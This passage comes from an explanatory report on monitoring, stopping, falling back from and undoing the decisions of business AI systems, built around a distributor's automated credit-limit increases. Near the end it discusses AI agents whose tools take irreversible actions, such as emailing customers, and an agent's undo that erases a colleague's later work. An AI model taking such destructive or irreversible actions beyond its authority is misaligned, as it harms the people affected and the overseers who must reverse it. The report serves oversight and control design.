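The distributor's test needed two groups, so *t* is 13 + 2 − 1 = 14 weeks and the exposure is 200 × 14 = 2,800 increases, 800 more than in the whole programme. The exposure would be much larger in consumer credit, where results take 12 to 36 months according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A lender making 200 loans a week would make more than 10,000 before the first results arrived.

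Lafrance and colleagues simulated how delays in receiving true results affect an alarm based on them, assuming 300 cases a day. The alarm fired after about ten days when the results were available at once, and after about 17 days when they came a week late. With a one-month delay, it never fired because the simulation covered only about 33 days and the alarm would have been due around day 40. Each day of delay therefore meant about 300 more cases before the alarm.

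An early proxy, such as late payments, shortens the wait. Suppose that four weeks after an increase, 6% of the distributor's customers normally have an invoice more than two weeks overdue, but 10% would if 5% of customers were going to default. The distributor can run the same test on late payments, using rates of 6% and 10%. If 20 customers in each of the first two groups are late, the score is 2.39 in week 5 and 4.78 in week 6. The alarm then sounds after five weeks, and the exposure falls to 200 × 5 = 1,000.

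The test's 1% false-alarm rate now applies to late payments, which can rise for harmless reasons. Customers may pay later just because the higher limit allows them to. Once the terms end, the distributor should check whether the late payers defaulted more often, and change the proxy if they didn't.

A staged start reduces exposure further. The distributor could raise 400 limits in the first two weeks and hold back the other 1,600 until it has evidence on both groups. If the true default rate is 2%, the delay costs money, because each increase would have earned an average of €150 per 13-week term. The table assumes that the test gives the right answer after two groups and that the €150 builds up evenly over time.

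| Plan | Limits raised before any alarm | Loss in one term if 5% default | Gain given up if 2% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, monitor defaults | 2,000 | €300,000 | None |
| No pause, monitor late payments | 1,000 | €150,000 | None |
| Raise 400, wait for late payments | 400 | €60,000 | €55,000 |
| Raise 400, wait for defaults | 400 | €60,000 | €222,000 |

Monitoring late payments is worthwhile, since it halves the loss for little more than the cost of the checks. Adding a three-week pause saves a further €90,000 if the prediction is wrong and costs €55,000 if it is right. The pause saves money on average only if the distributor sees at least a 38% chance that the true rate is 5%. Waiting for defaults delays 1,600 increases by 12 weeks, which is hard to justify here. A staged start makes more sense if the results arrive within days, if the firm can't undo the actions, or if the possible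 loss would threaten its survival.

### Checking a few cases early

Some results are missing only because they are expensive to establish. An insurer that uses AI to approve claims can't afford to have an expert examine all of them, but it can pay for a small sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such a sample with automatic labels for the remaining cases. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

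Error rate = (error rate by automatic labels, unchecked cases) + (true error rate − error rate by automatic labels, checked cases)

Suppose a second AI system reviews thousands of claims and concludes that the first system was wrong about 8% of them. In a sample of 200 claims, the second system also finds errors in 8%, but experts find errors in only 5%. The estimated error rate is 8% + (5% − 8%) = 5%. The large number of automatic labels reduces the effect of chance, and the experts' sample corrects the second system's bias.

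Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. They gradually degraded the images until the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised the alarm. In a second test, a language model's error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

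These gains are small compared with the remaining delays. The default setting also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a firm that wanted 1% would have to wait longer. The method can't speed up the distributor's results either, because no expert can know in week 2 whether a customer will default in week 10.

### What official texts ask for

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' models with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets, according to its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

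The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. If errors are material or persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance gives no figures for these thresholds and does not specify when a bank should stop using a model. It mentions limiting a model's use, or monitoring it more closely, when a bank has to start using it before validation is complete. A staged start is one way to limit use.

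SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so if the distributor were a large bank, it would cover the scoring model but not the language model that writes the explanations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

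Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act will become binding in December 2027 at the earliest, and only for high-risk systems. It requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

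The European Commission's *Article 79* uses "risk" to mean only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A recruitment system that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin could trigger the duty to suspend, but one that merely selects poor salespeople would not. Lost profit doesn't count, so the distributor would have no duty to stop under this article even if its system were high-risk and its customers kept defaulting.

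The article also requires much less evidence than the sequential test. After a credible complaint of discrimination, a firm could have reason to consider that a system may present a risk, long before any score reached 4.50. A firm should therefore keep its legal trigger separate from its commercial ones. The regulation of July 2026 in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the Commission to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which may help with the format.

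### How to write a trigger

"We will review the programme if defaults look high" is not a trigger, because people can disagree about whether the condition has been met and nobody has to do anything by a certain date. A usable trigger has six parts. For late payments, the distributor might write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Customers with an invoice more than 14 days overdue, four weeks after the increase |
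| Threshold | A score of 4.50 in a test of 6% against 10% |
| Time window | Every Monday from week 5, counting all groups since week 1 |
| Customer segment | All customers in the programme |
| Named person | Credit controller, or the finance director if the controller is away |
| Deadline | No further increases after noon that Monday |

Whether an alarm sounds can depend on which customers are grouped together. Suppose 15% of the 150 roofing companies default but only 2% of the other 1,850 customers do. The overall rate is about 3%. In the test of 2% against 5%, the score tends to fall whenever the rate is below 3.3%, so the alarm would probably never sound, and the distributor would lose about €172,500 on the roofers. It could keep a separate score for them, but a second test adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at about 1%, the distributor could allow each test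 0.5% and raise both thresholds to ln 180 = 5.19.

The named person needs the authority to stop the programme and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on it continuing. The deadline should come before the next batch of actions, because every week of discussion adds another 200 increases.

Firms should set the threshold before they see the data and then test whether the trigger works. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, did both for credit-risk models. They fixed their thresholds and decision rules before interpreting the results, and added artificial shifts to the data to test whether the protocol would detect them. It responded only to the larger shifts, so they could not rule out subtler problems. The distributor could similarly add invented late payers to a copy of its data. If the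 trigger responds only when 40 customers in a group of 200, or 20%, pay late, it would miss a rise from 6% to 10%.

### Whether automatic triggers cause needless stops

Some automatic triggers will stop good programmes for no reason, but the distributor can estimate the cost. Suppose a false alarm over late payments in week 6 halts the programme for two weeks while staff investigate. The distributor loses two weeks of expected gain on each of the 1,000 remaining increases, or about €23,000 in total. If there is a 95% chance that the 2% prediction is right and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the expected cost is about €220.

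If there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 5%, and the test detects it nine times out of ten, the trigger saves an average of about €6,750. Even if harmless causes of late payment raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, the expected cost would be about €4,400, less than the saving.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a firm has many triggers. If twenty independent triggers each have a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The firm can reserve automatic stops for a few strong signals and let weaker ones, such as a high population stability index (PSI), lead only to a check of sample cases.

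Stopping can also do harm. If a hospital supplier's ordering system halts on a false alarm, the hospital may run out of medicines. In such cases, the trigger should require a person to check each order while deliveries continue. The firm can also let the named person overrule an alarm, provided they record a reason before the deadline and someone outside the programme reviews it within a few days. Without these conditions, staff who want the programme to continue can explain away every alarm.

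## What to fall back to, and when to resume

Suppose the distributor has been monitoring late payments, and its alarm sounds in week 6. The credit controller stops the increases by noon that Monday, as the trigger requires. By then, the distributor has raised 1,000 customers' limits, and another 1,000 customers are waiting for a decision.

A fallback applies only to decisions the firm has yet to make. The first 1,000 customers keep their higher credit limits, because lowering them would be a reversal, which has drawbacks of its own. A fallback also gives the firm another way to decide, which a shutdown doesn't. The distributor could leave the system running while staff make the decisions, and later compare its recommendations with their decisions.

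The fallback also has to cover customers whose limits the distributor has already raised, because each renewal is a new decision. Renewals are easy to overlook, and the first are due in week 14.

### From closer review to a full stop

| Step | What the distributor would do | Trigger it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Read 20 files from each list before approving it | A weak signal, such as a shift in the customer mix |
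| Smaller limits | Raise limits by €2,000 instead of €10,000 | Late payments that are rising but still below the threshold |
| Freeze on new actions | Raise no limits for now | A missing or stale input that the firm expects to repair soon |
| Earlier model or fixed rule | Return to scoring model 4.1, or refuse anyone with an invoice more than 60 days late | Errors that began with a new version |
| Human decision | Have credit staff decide each case | Conditions that no available model has learned from, such as the collapse of a large builder |
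| Full stop | Disconnect the system and cancel any changes still in the queue | Actions nobody authorised, a breach of the law, or losses that grow faster than staff can find the cause |

A firm doesn't have to try the milder steps first. It can also combine steps, or adjust the model's output, which the Federal Reserve's guidance calls an overlay. For example, the distributor could multiply every predicted risk by 2.5, in case a predicted 2% is really 5%. Only customers originally predicted to be below 1.4% would then stay under the break-even rate of 3.5%.

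How the fallbacks rank in severity depends on the business. Under a freeze, the distributor's customers keep their old limits and can go on buying. A food wholesaler that froze its orders would run out of stock within days, so it would do better to return to an older ordering rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Going back to an earlier version of a system can make a fault worse, even if that version used to work. The US broker Knight Capital made a serious fault worse this way. Its trading software was conventional, not AI, but a firm could make the same mistake with an AI system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the facts. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

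Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the program's eight servers. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function. During the 2012 installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to the eighth server, and no second technician checked the work.

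From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then sent orders continuously, because Power Peg's check for when to stop no longer worked.

Staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and new orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the fault spread. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight.

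The old code had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag, and Knight brought it back while orders were carrying the flag. The distributor could make a similar mistake if it returned to model 4.1 after changing the format of its payment data for model 4.2. The older model might treat an empty field as "no late payments". Running model 4.1 on a copy of this week's data would reveal the problem before any customer received a new limit.

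According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. When losses mount this quickly, a firm should disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

### Old methods and shared data

An older method can also fail because business conditions have changed since the firm last used it. For instance, if roofers now pay on time until their cash runs out, the distributor's old 60-day rule will approve them just as the AI system did. A firm that keeps running its old method alongside the new one can find such weaknesses before it needs the fallback. Firms should also ask their AI supplier how long earlier models will stay available.

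Switching to a fallback doesn't help if it uses the same faulty data. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns that shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at once. If the credit agency wrongly reports that customer 0583 pays on time, model 4.2, model 4.1 and an experienced credit analyst may all approve the increase. The distributor should list the inputs for each fallback and keep at least one that doesn't depend on the agency. For example, staff could use the distributor's own invoices and phone the customer's other suppliers.

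### Forty reviews a week

The distributor's credit staff can review 40 customers a week, at an hour each. The system handled 200 a week, so 160 would go undecided each week. By the end of week 10, when the programme should have finished, 800 customers would still be waiting, and staff would need another 20 weeks to review them.

The options below are for the 1,000 customers due in weeks 6 to 10. Suppose a review costs €60, and staff turn down 20% of customers, including 60% of those who would default. The old rule costs almost nothing to apply, but it turns down 30% of customers and only 40% of those who would default. At a 5% default rate, the distributor's expected gain per reviewed customer is 0.8 × €350 − 0.4 × 5% × €10,000 − €60 = €20.

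| Option | Customers decided by end of week 10 | Result per term if 2% would default | Result per term if 5% would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following the system | 1,000 | +€150,000 | −€150,000 |
| Freeze everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff review 40 a week, the rest wait | 200 | +€28,000 | +€4,000 |
| Staff review 40 a week, the rest get €2,000 | 1,000 | +€52,000 | −€20,000 |
| Staff review 40 a week, old rule for the rest | 1,000 | +€128,000 | −€40,000 |
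| Hire four more reviewers | 1,000 | +€140,000 | +€20,000 |

The figures that make hiring look attractive are based on four experienced reviewers starting on Monday. If the distributor needs five weeks to find and train them, they will start after week 10.

The best of the other options depends on how likely the 5% rate is. If the distributor gave it a one-in-twenty chance at the start, the late-payment score of 4.78 raises that to about 86%, provided late payments predict defaults as well as the test assumes. At that probability, letting the other 160 customers wait is better than applying the old rule to them. The old rule is better if the probability falls below about 69%, for instance if the distributor finds a harmless reason for some of the late payments.

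Human review can't remain the only fallback for long. When renewals start in week 14, 680 customers will still be waiting for a first decision, and another 200 a week will need a renewal. Staff could review 200 customers a week by spending 12 minutes on each instead of an hour, but they would have to skip most of the checks that make a review useful.

### Whether people lose skills they leave to AI

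The calculation assumes staff can still judge a customer without the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as people making worse decisions after AI assistance ends than they would have made if they had never had it. It describes the evidence for deskilling as nascent.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the most discussed field study, in which Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

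The study was not randomised, and AI may not have caused the fall. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so a heavier workload could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the two groups of patients differed and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly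 different from their rate before AI. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, and most doctors used AI for only about 100 to 300 procedures.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but on simpler tasks and over shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant for the last three. In their better-controlled experiment, with 585 participants in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of these three problems and the others 77%. Of the AI users, 61% had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved only 65%, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't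 show what years of reliance do to a skilled employee.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and were not significantly faster at the task. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they couldn't do parts of their job without AI. The distributor should therefore be most cautious about relying on credit staff who joined after it introduced the system, since they may never have set a limit themselves.

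A firm can also lose skill when experienced people leave. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that the carmaker Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after its AI quality-control tools fell short. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, acknowledged in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* that the company had wrongly expected that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, he also said that Ford had not preserved its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left. Veteran specialists now lead mandatory quality reviews at Ford.

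In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mass-market brands in a survey of new-car quality. The 350 engineers may have contributed, but the evidence comes mainly from Ford's own executives. Ford has not said that it dismissed all 350 because of AI, and it still uses AI tools alongside them.

Keeping people in practice costs money while the AI system works well. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. In the model, involving a worker who is less productive than the AI lowers output today but preserves skill for when the AI fails. If workers can't change employers, the firm gains most by involving the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can leave, the firm may gain more by concentrating on more skilled workers, who value jobs that develop their abilities. Singh and colleagues have not tested these predictions on real firms,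 but they list methods that institutions already use, such as requiring staff to handle some cases without AI or to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The distributor's staff could decide on ten customers a week this way, at a cost of €600.

### Testing the switch

An untested fallback may fail the first time a firm uses it. The distributor can rehearse by having the credit controller order a stop one Monday without warning. It should time how long the system takes to stop, check whether any approved increases still reach the accounts system, and count how many customers' cases staff decide that week. The figure of 40 should come from a rehearsal, since someone estimating it could easily overlook the files that take three hours.

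Rehearsals carry risks too. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using test data. When trading began on Monday, one of Knight's trading desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The distributor should confirm that it has returned to live data before it ends a rehearsal.

### Conditions for resuming

When a firm writes the trigger, it should also decide what would allow it to resume. Otherwise, the fallback may end as soon as somebody loses patience, or continue for years because nobody is responsible for ending it.

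The firm first has to find the cause. Suppose the distributor discovers that model 4.2 treats missing payment data as "paid on time". If this explains the alarm, late payers should be much more common among customers with missing data. If they are spread evenly, the distributor has found a fault but probably not the main cause. It should also check whether the model misreads other missing data. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents with changes that would prevent only an exact repeat.

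Next, the distributor should test the corrected model on the cases it recorded, using the inputs it stored at the time. It should withhold half of the 1,000 cases from the supplier, who might otherwise fit the correction to the test cases. Data on late payments for all 1,000 customers will be available in week 9, and data on defaults in week 18.

Suppose 25 of the 500 withheld customers default, and the distributor loses €75,000 on the 500 overall. If the corrected model would have approved 380 of them, seven of whom defaulted, the distributor would have earned €63,000. This is encouraging, but with seven defaults among 380 customers, the true default rate could still be slightly above the break-even rate. The test also doesn't cover customers the old model turned down.

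The distributor should therefore restart on a small scale with a new threshold. It has less reason to trust the system than in January, so it could accept a 5% chance of a false alarm instead of 1% in return for a quicker stop. With the chance of missing a real problem still at 10%, it would stop the programme if the late-payment test's score rose to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and could return to 200 a week if the score fell to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The score starts again at zero, and the test needs about 200 customers on average to reach one of these limits.

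At 40 increases a week, staff could check every recommendation, and the distributor would typically have its answer after eight weeks and 320 increases. At 100 a week, the answer would take only five weeks but 500 increases, and staff could check only two in five recommendations. The slower restart is safer if the cause is still in doubt.

### Who decides

The person who runs the system usually knows most about it and should present the evidence for resuming. But that person may have chosen the system, or have a budget or bonus that depends on it. At the distributor, the credit manager approved every list, so she would be judging her own work. The supplier also has an interest in a quick restart.

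The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that models be subject to "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise them, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about changes. A junior analyst may have the expertise but not the standing, while a managing director who promised the board a successful programme may not be independent. If nobody inside the firm qualifies, the firm can hire an outsider. Knight's settlement required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

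The distributor could let the credit controller stop the programme without anyone else's approval but require both the credit manager and the finance director to agree before it resumes. It is reasonable to make stopping easier than restarting because a needless two-week stop costs about €23,000, whereas wrongly resuming all 1,000 increases could cost €150,000 a term.

An independent decision maker can also be too cautious, because people notice defaults more easily than sales that never happened. So the finance director should see a weekly estimate of what the fallback costs. If the original 2% prediction was right, each week of a complete freeze costs about €11,500.

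## Undoing actions inside computer systems

A fallback covers future decisions, but the distributor also has to deal with those it has already made. On 16 February, the credit agency corrected its report on customer 0583, the roofing company whose limit the distributor had raised four weeks earlier. By then, other software had acted on the new limit, so changing it back to €30,000 would correct only one of several records.

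### Finding the affected set

The affected set consists of all actions, records and later decisions that rested on a given recommendation or input. To find it, a firm can treat its records as a graph, in which each record is a node and links run from it to the records that relied on it. The identifiers in the decision record supply these links. Suppose the distributor has seven nodes for customer 0583:

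| Node | Record | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agency report of 12 January: pays other suppliers on time | False |
| B | Recommendation to raise the limit to €40,000 | A, together with the customer's own invoices |
| C | Limit raised on 20 January | B |
| D | Order for €12,000 of roof tiles accepted on 3 February, taking the customer's debt to €38,000 | C |
| E | Replacement tiles ordered from the manufacturer on 4 February | D |
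| F | Customer marked as a reliable payer on 21 January | Either A or the customer's own invoices |
| G | Delivery fee waived on 5 February | F |

The accounts software accepted the tile order automatically, and would have refused it under the old limit. The distributor's policy is to mark customers as reliable payers if the agency reports that they pay on time, or if they pay the distributor less than a week late on average. Customer 0583 pays four days late.

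The distributor can then work through the graph:

1. Mark the false input, A.
2. Follow the links forward and suspend every record they lead to, which here means B to G.
3. Reinstate any suspended record that still has enough support from records outside the suspended group. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. Treat the records that remain suspended as the affected set.

In step 3, F comes back because the invoices are enough on their own, and G comes back with it. The affected set is B, C, D and E.

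B needs a closer look because the invoices also supported a higher limit. If the scoring model still estimates the risk to be below the break-even rate when rerun with the corrected report, the recommendation and everything that followed from it remain justified.

The distributor suspends everything before it reinstates anything because records can support each other in a circle. Suppose the software marks another customer as reliable because its limit is high, and keeps the limit high because the customer is reliable. If the distributor checked the records one at a time, each would seem justified by the other. Once both are suspended, the distributor can't reinstate either without support from outside the circle.

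The method goes back to the truth maintenance system that computer scientist Jon Doyle published in 1979. The program stored the reasons for each of its beliefs. When an assumption turned out to be false, the program withdrew the beliefs that depended on that assumption, except those with other adequate reasons. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) later published PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording which data an activity used, what it produced and who was responsible. PROV can describe the links in the distributor's graph, but the distributor would have to add information about which reasons are sufficient on their own.

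Database researchers use a more mechanical test. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) study transactions, which are groups of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. They define one transaction as dependent on another if it read a value that the other wrote and no third transaction had yet replaced. A firm can apply this test only if its software logs what it reads, but database recovery logs usually contain only changes.

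### Copies without links

The graph covers only what the firm has linked, and a lot of business data leaves the linked systems. A sales manager might export the list of reliable payers to a spreadsheet in January and use it for a promotion in April. Because the spreadsheet isn't linked to the agency's report, a search of the graph won't find it.

AI agents that keep information between tasks add more places where copies can survive. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, points out that a deleted record can remain in data the agent derived from it, such as a summary. It also argues that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them.

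An error is even harder to undo once a model has been trained on it. If the supplier of the scoring model retrains it in March on the distributor's records, the false report on customer 0583 becomes part of the training data. The new model has no entry for customer 0583 to correct, so the supplier would have to correct the data and train the model again. One false report among thousands seldom justifies this, but a fault that misread the payment data of 300 customers might. To find out which faulty records a model was trained on, the supplier needs a list of the records it used for each version.

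A firm can't link everything, but it can log each export with the date, the recipient and the record numbers. With that log, the distributor can ask the sales manager about the January spreadsheet when the agency's correction arrives. To find unlogged exports, it can search shared folders and mailboxes for the customer's number.

### Restoration and its requirements

Once the distributor knows the affected set, it has to decide what to do about each item. *Restoration* returns a system or record to its exact earlier state. *Compensation* is a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the effects of an earlier one without erasing it. The *residue* is whatever remains changed afterwards.

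Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The person or program that has to undo the action already has the authority to write the earlier state back, without needing anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

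A log that contains the old credit limit meets only the first requirement. Someone still needs permission to restore that limit, and a customer who has seen the new one will still know about it.

For customer 0583, the distributor met all three requirements for only one night. The accounts system changed the limit at 17:05 on 20 January and kept the old figure, which the credit controller could have restored. The next morning, the distributor emailed the customer about the increase. After that, the distributor could still change the figure in its system, but the customer might already be planning a larger order. Delaying such emails by a few days would give the distributor more time to correct errors without involving the customer.

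### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort AI agents' tools into five classes, from R0 to R4. They classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to other software. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Example | What an agent may do | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Read a customer's invoices | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
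| R1, restorable | Edit an internal note after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | Cancel an order for a known fee | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Remove a colleague's access to the accounts system | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Email a customer | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. The share of agents' changes that are irreversible in practice may differ, because firms use some tools far more often than others. Each tool's class also reflects its broadest effect, even though a particular use may be harmless.

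The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. Sufi was the only human reviewer, and for most tools he approved ratings that an AI had proposed. He rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft on 75 of them. In 67 of the other 73 cases, he chose a higher class, meaning he considered the tool harder to undo. He left only one of the 31 tools labelled as restorable in that class. Part of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change and who would have to carry out the recovery. A firm can use the classes to organise its own list of tools, but it should test each claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

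The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a simple input field came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

### When an old copy erases new work

The simplest way to undo a change is to restore a backup made before it. The distributor could restore its customer database from the backup of 19 January, the day before it raised customer 0583's credit limit. The limit would be €30,000 again, but the distributor would also lose four weeks of records of payments, new orders and address changes, along with hundreds of other credit increases that may have been sound.

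Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale. They had an agent edit text files, sometimes added a colleague's later edit, and then tried three methods of removing the agent's edit. One method, a *three-way merge*, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the old copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
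|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

The results were the same for all four test files. Whenever the colleague's work was lost, the file matched its original state exactly, so it would have passed a check that only compared it with the old copy. Firms therefore also need to check that legitimate later changes are still there.

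A command to undo the last change can be just as risky. Waghmare and Sufi ran one in Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their files, after a colleague had saved newer work. The command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

A safer command specifies the exact change and the condition for making it. The distributor could tell its database to set the limit of customer 0583 to €30,000 only if it is still €40,000. If somebody has meanwhile set it to €35,000, the command does nothing and a person can look into it. Waghmare and Sufi tested commands like this on a small database. The commands restored the old value if nobody had changed that row since, and left newer values alone.

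All these tests used invented data and made one change at a time. On a busy system, a colleague might save an edit between the check and the restoration, which Waghmare and Sufi didn't test.

### Compensation and what it leaves behind

Databases can cancel a transaction that fails halfway through, but they treat a completed, or *committed*, transaction as permanent. Korth and colleagues noticed that this leaves no remedy for transactions that were "committed erroneously", where the system worked correctly but someone later discovers an outside reason why the decision was wrong. A credit increase based on a false agency report is one example.

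The database could undo such a transaction together with everything that depended on it. But other transactions may depend on those in turn, so the cancellations could spread without limit. Korth and colleagues instead propose a *compensating transaction*, which offsets the mistaken one and leaves the dependent ones in place. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop, which gives a refund or store credit, depending on its policy. The shop must also decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it has ordered and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list.

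Compensation can leave some effects behind even when every step works. Korth and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat flight on which a group books five seats, a family then asks for three, and the group later cancels.

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| Group books five seats | 100 | 10 |
| Family asks for three seats | 100 | 11 |
| Group cancels | 95 | 11 |
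| *If the group had never booked* | *98* | *10* |

The cancellation returned all five seats, but the family still has no flight. Korth and colleagues call a compensation *sound* if it leaves no such difference:

*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

*S* is the starting state. *X* is the full history, including the mistaken transaction and its compensation, and *Y* is a history with only the dependent transactions. In the example, *X* ends with 95 seats reserved and *Y* with 98, so the compensation is not sound. Korth and colleagues still consider it acceptable, as an airline probably would.

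They also prove that a compensation is sound if its operations *commute* with those of the dependent transactions, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Suppose the distributor raises a customer's limit from €30,000 to €40,000 by mistake, and later adds €5,000 for an unrelated reason. Subtracting €10,000 leaves €35,000, the same limit as without the mistake. If the later change is instead a 10% increase for all customers, the limit goes from €40,000 to €44,000, and subtracting €10,000 leaves €34,000, when it would have been €33,000 without the mistake. The distributor then has to recalculate the 10% increase as well, or accept a limit that is €1,000 too high.

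Korth and colleagues leave out actions that nobody can take back or compensate for. Their examples are dispensing money and firing a missile.

### A saga in which a compensation fails

Business processes often involve several systems, and no single database can cancel all the steps at once. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long process into a series of smaller transactions, each with its own compensation. They called such a series a *saga*. If a saga has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

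*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T<sub>j</sub>*, *C<sub>j</sub>*, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose a customer of the distributor orders a sealant that is out of stock. The AI system recommends a substitute, and the web shop sells it to the customer for €900. The next morning, the manufacturer corrects its data sheet because the substitute damages the roofing material the customer uses.

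| Step | Action | Compensation | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the customer's card | Refund €900 | Card fees |
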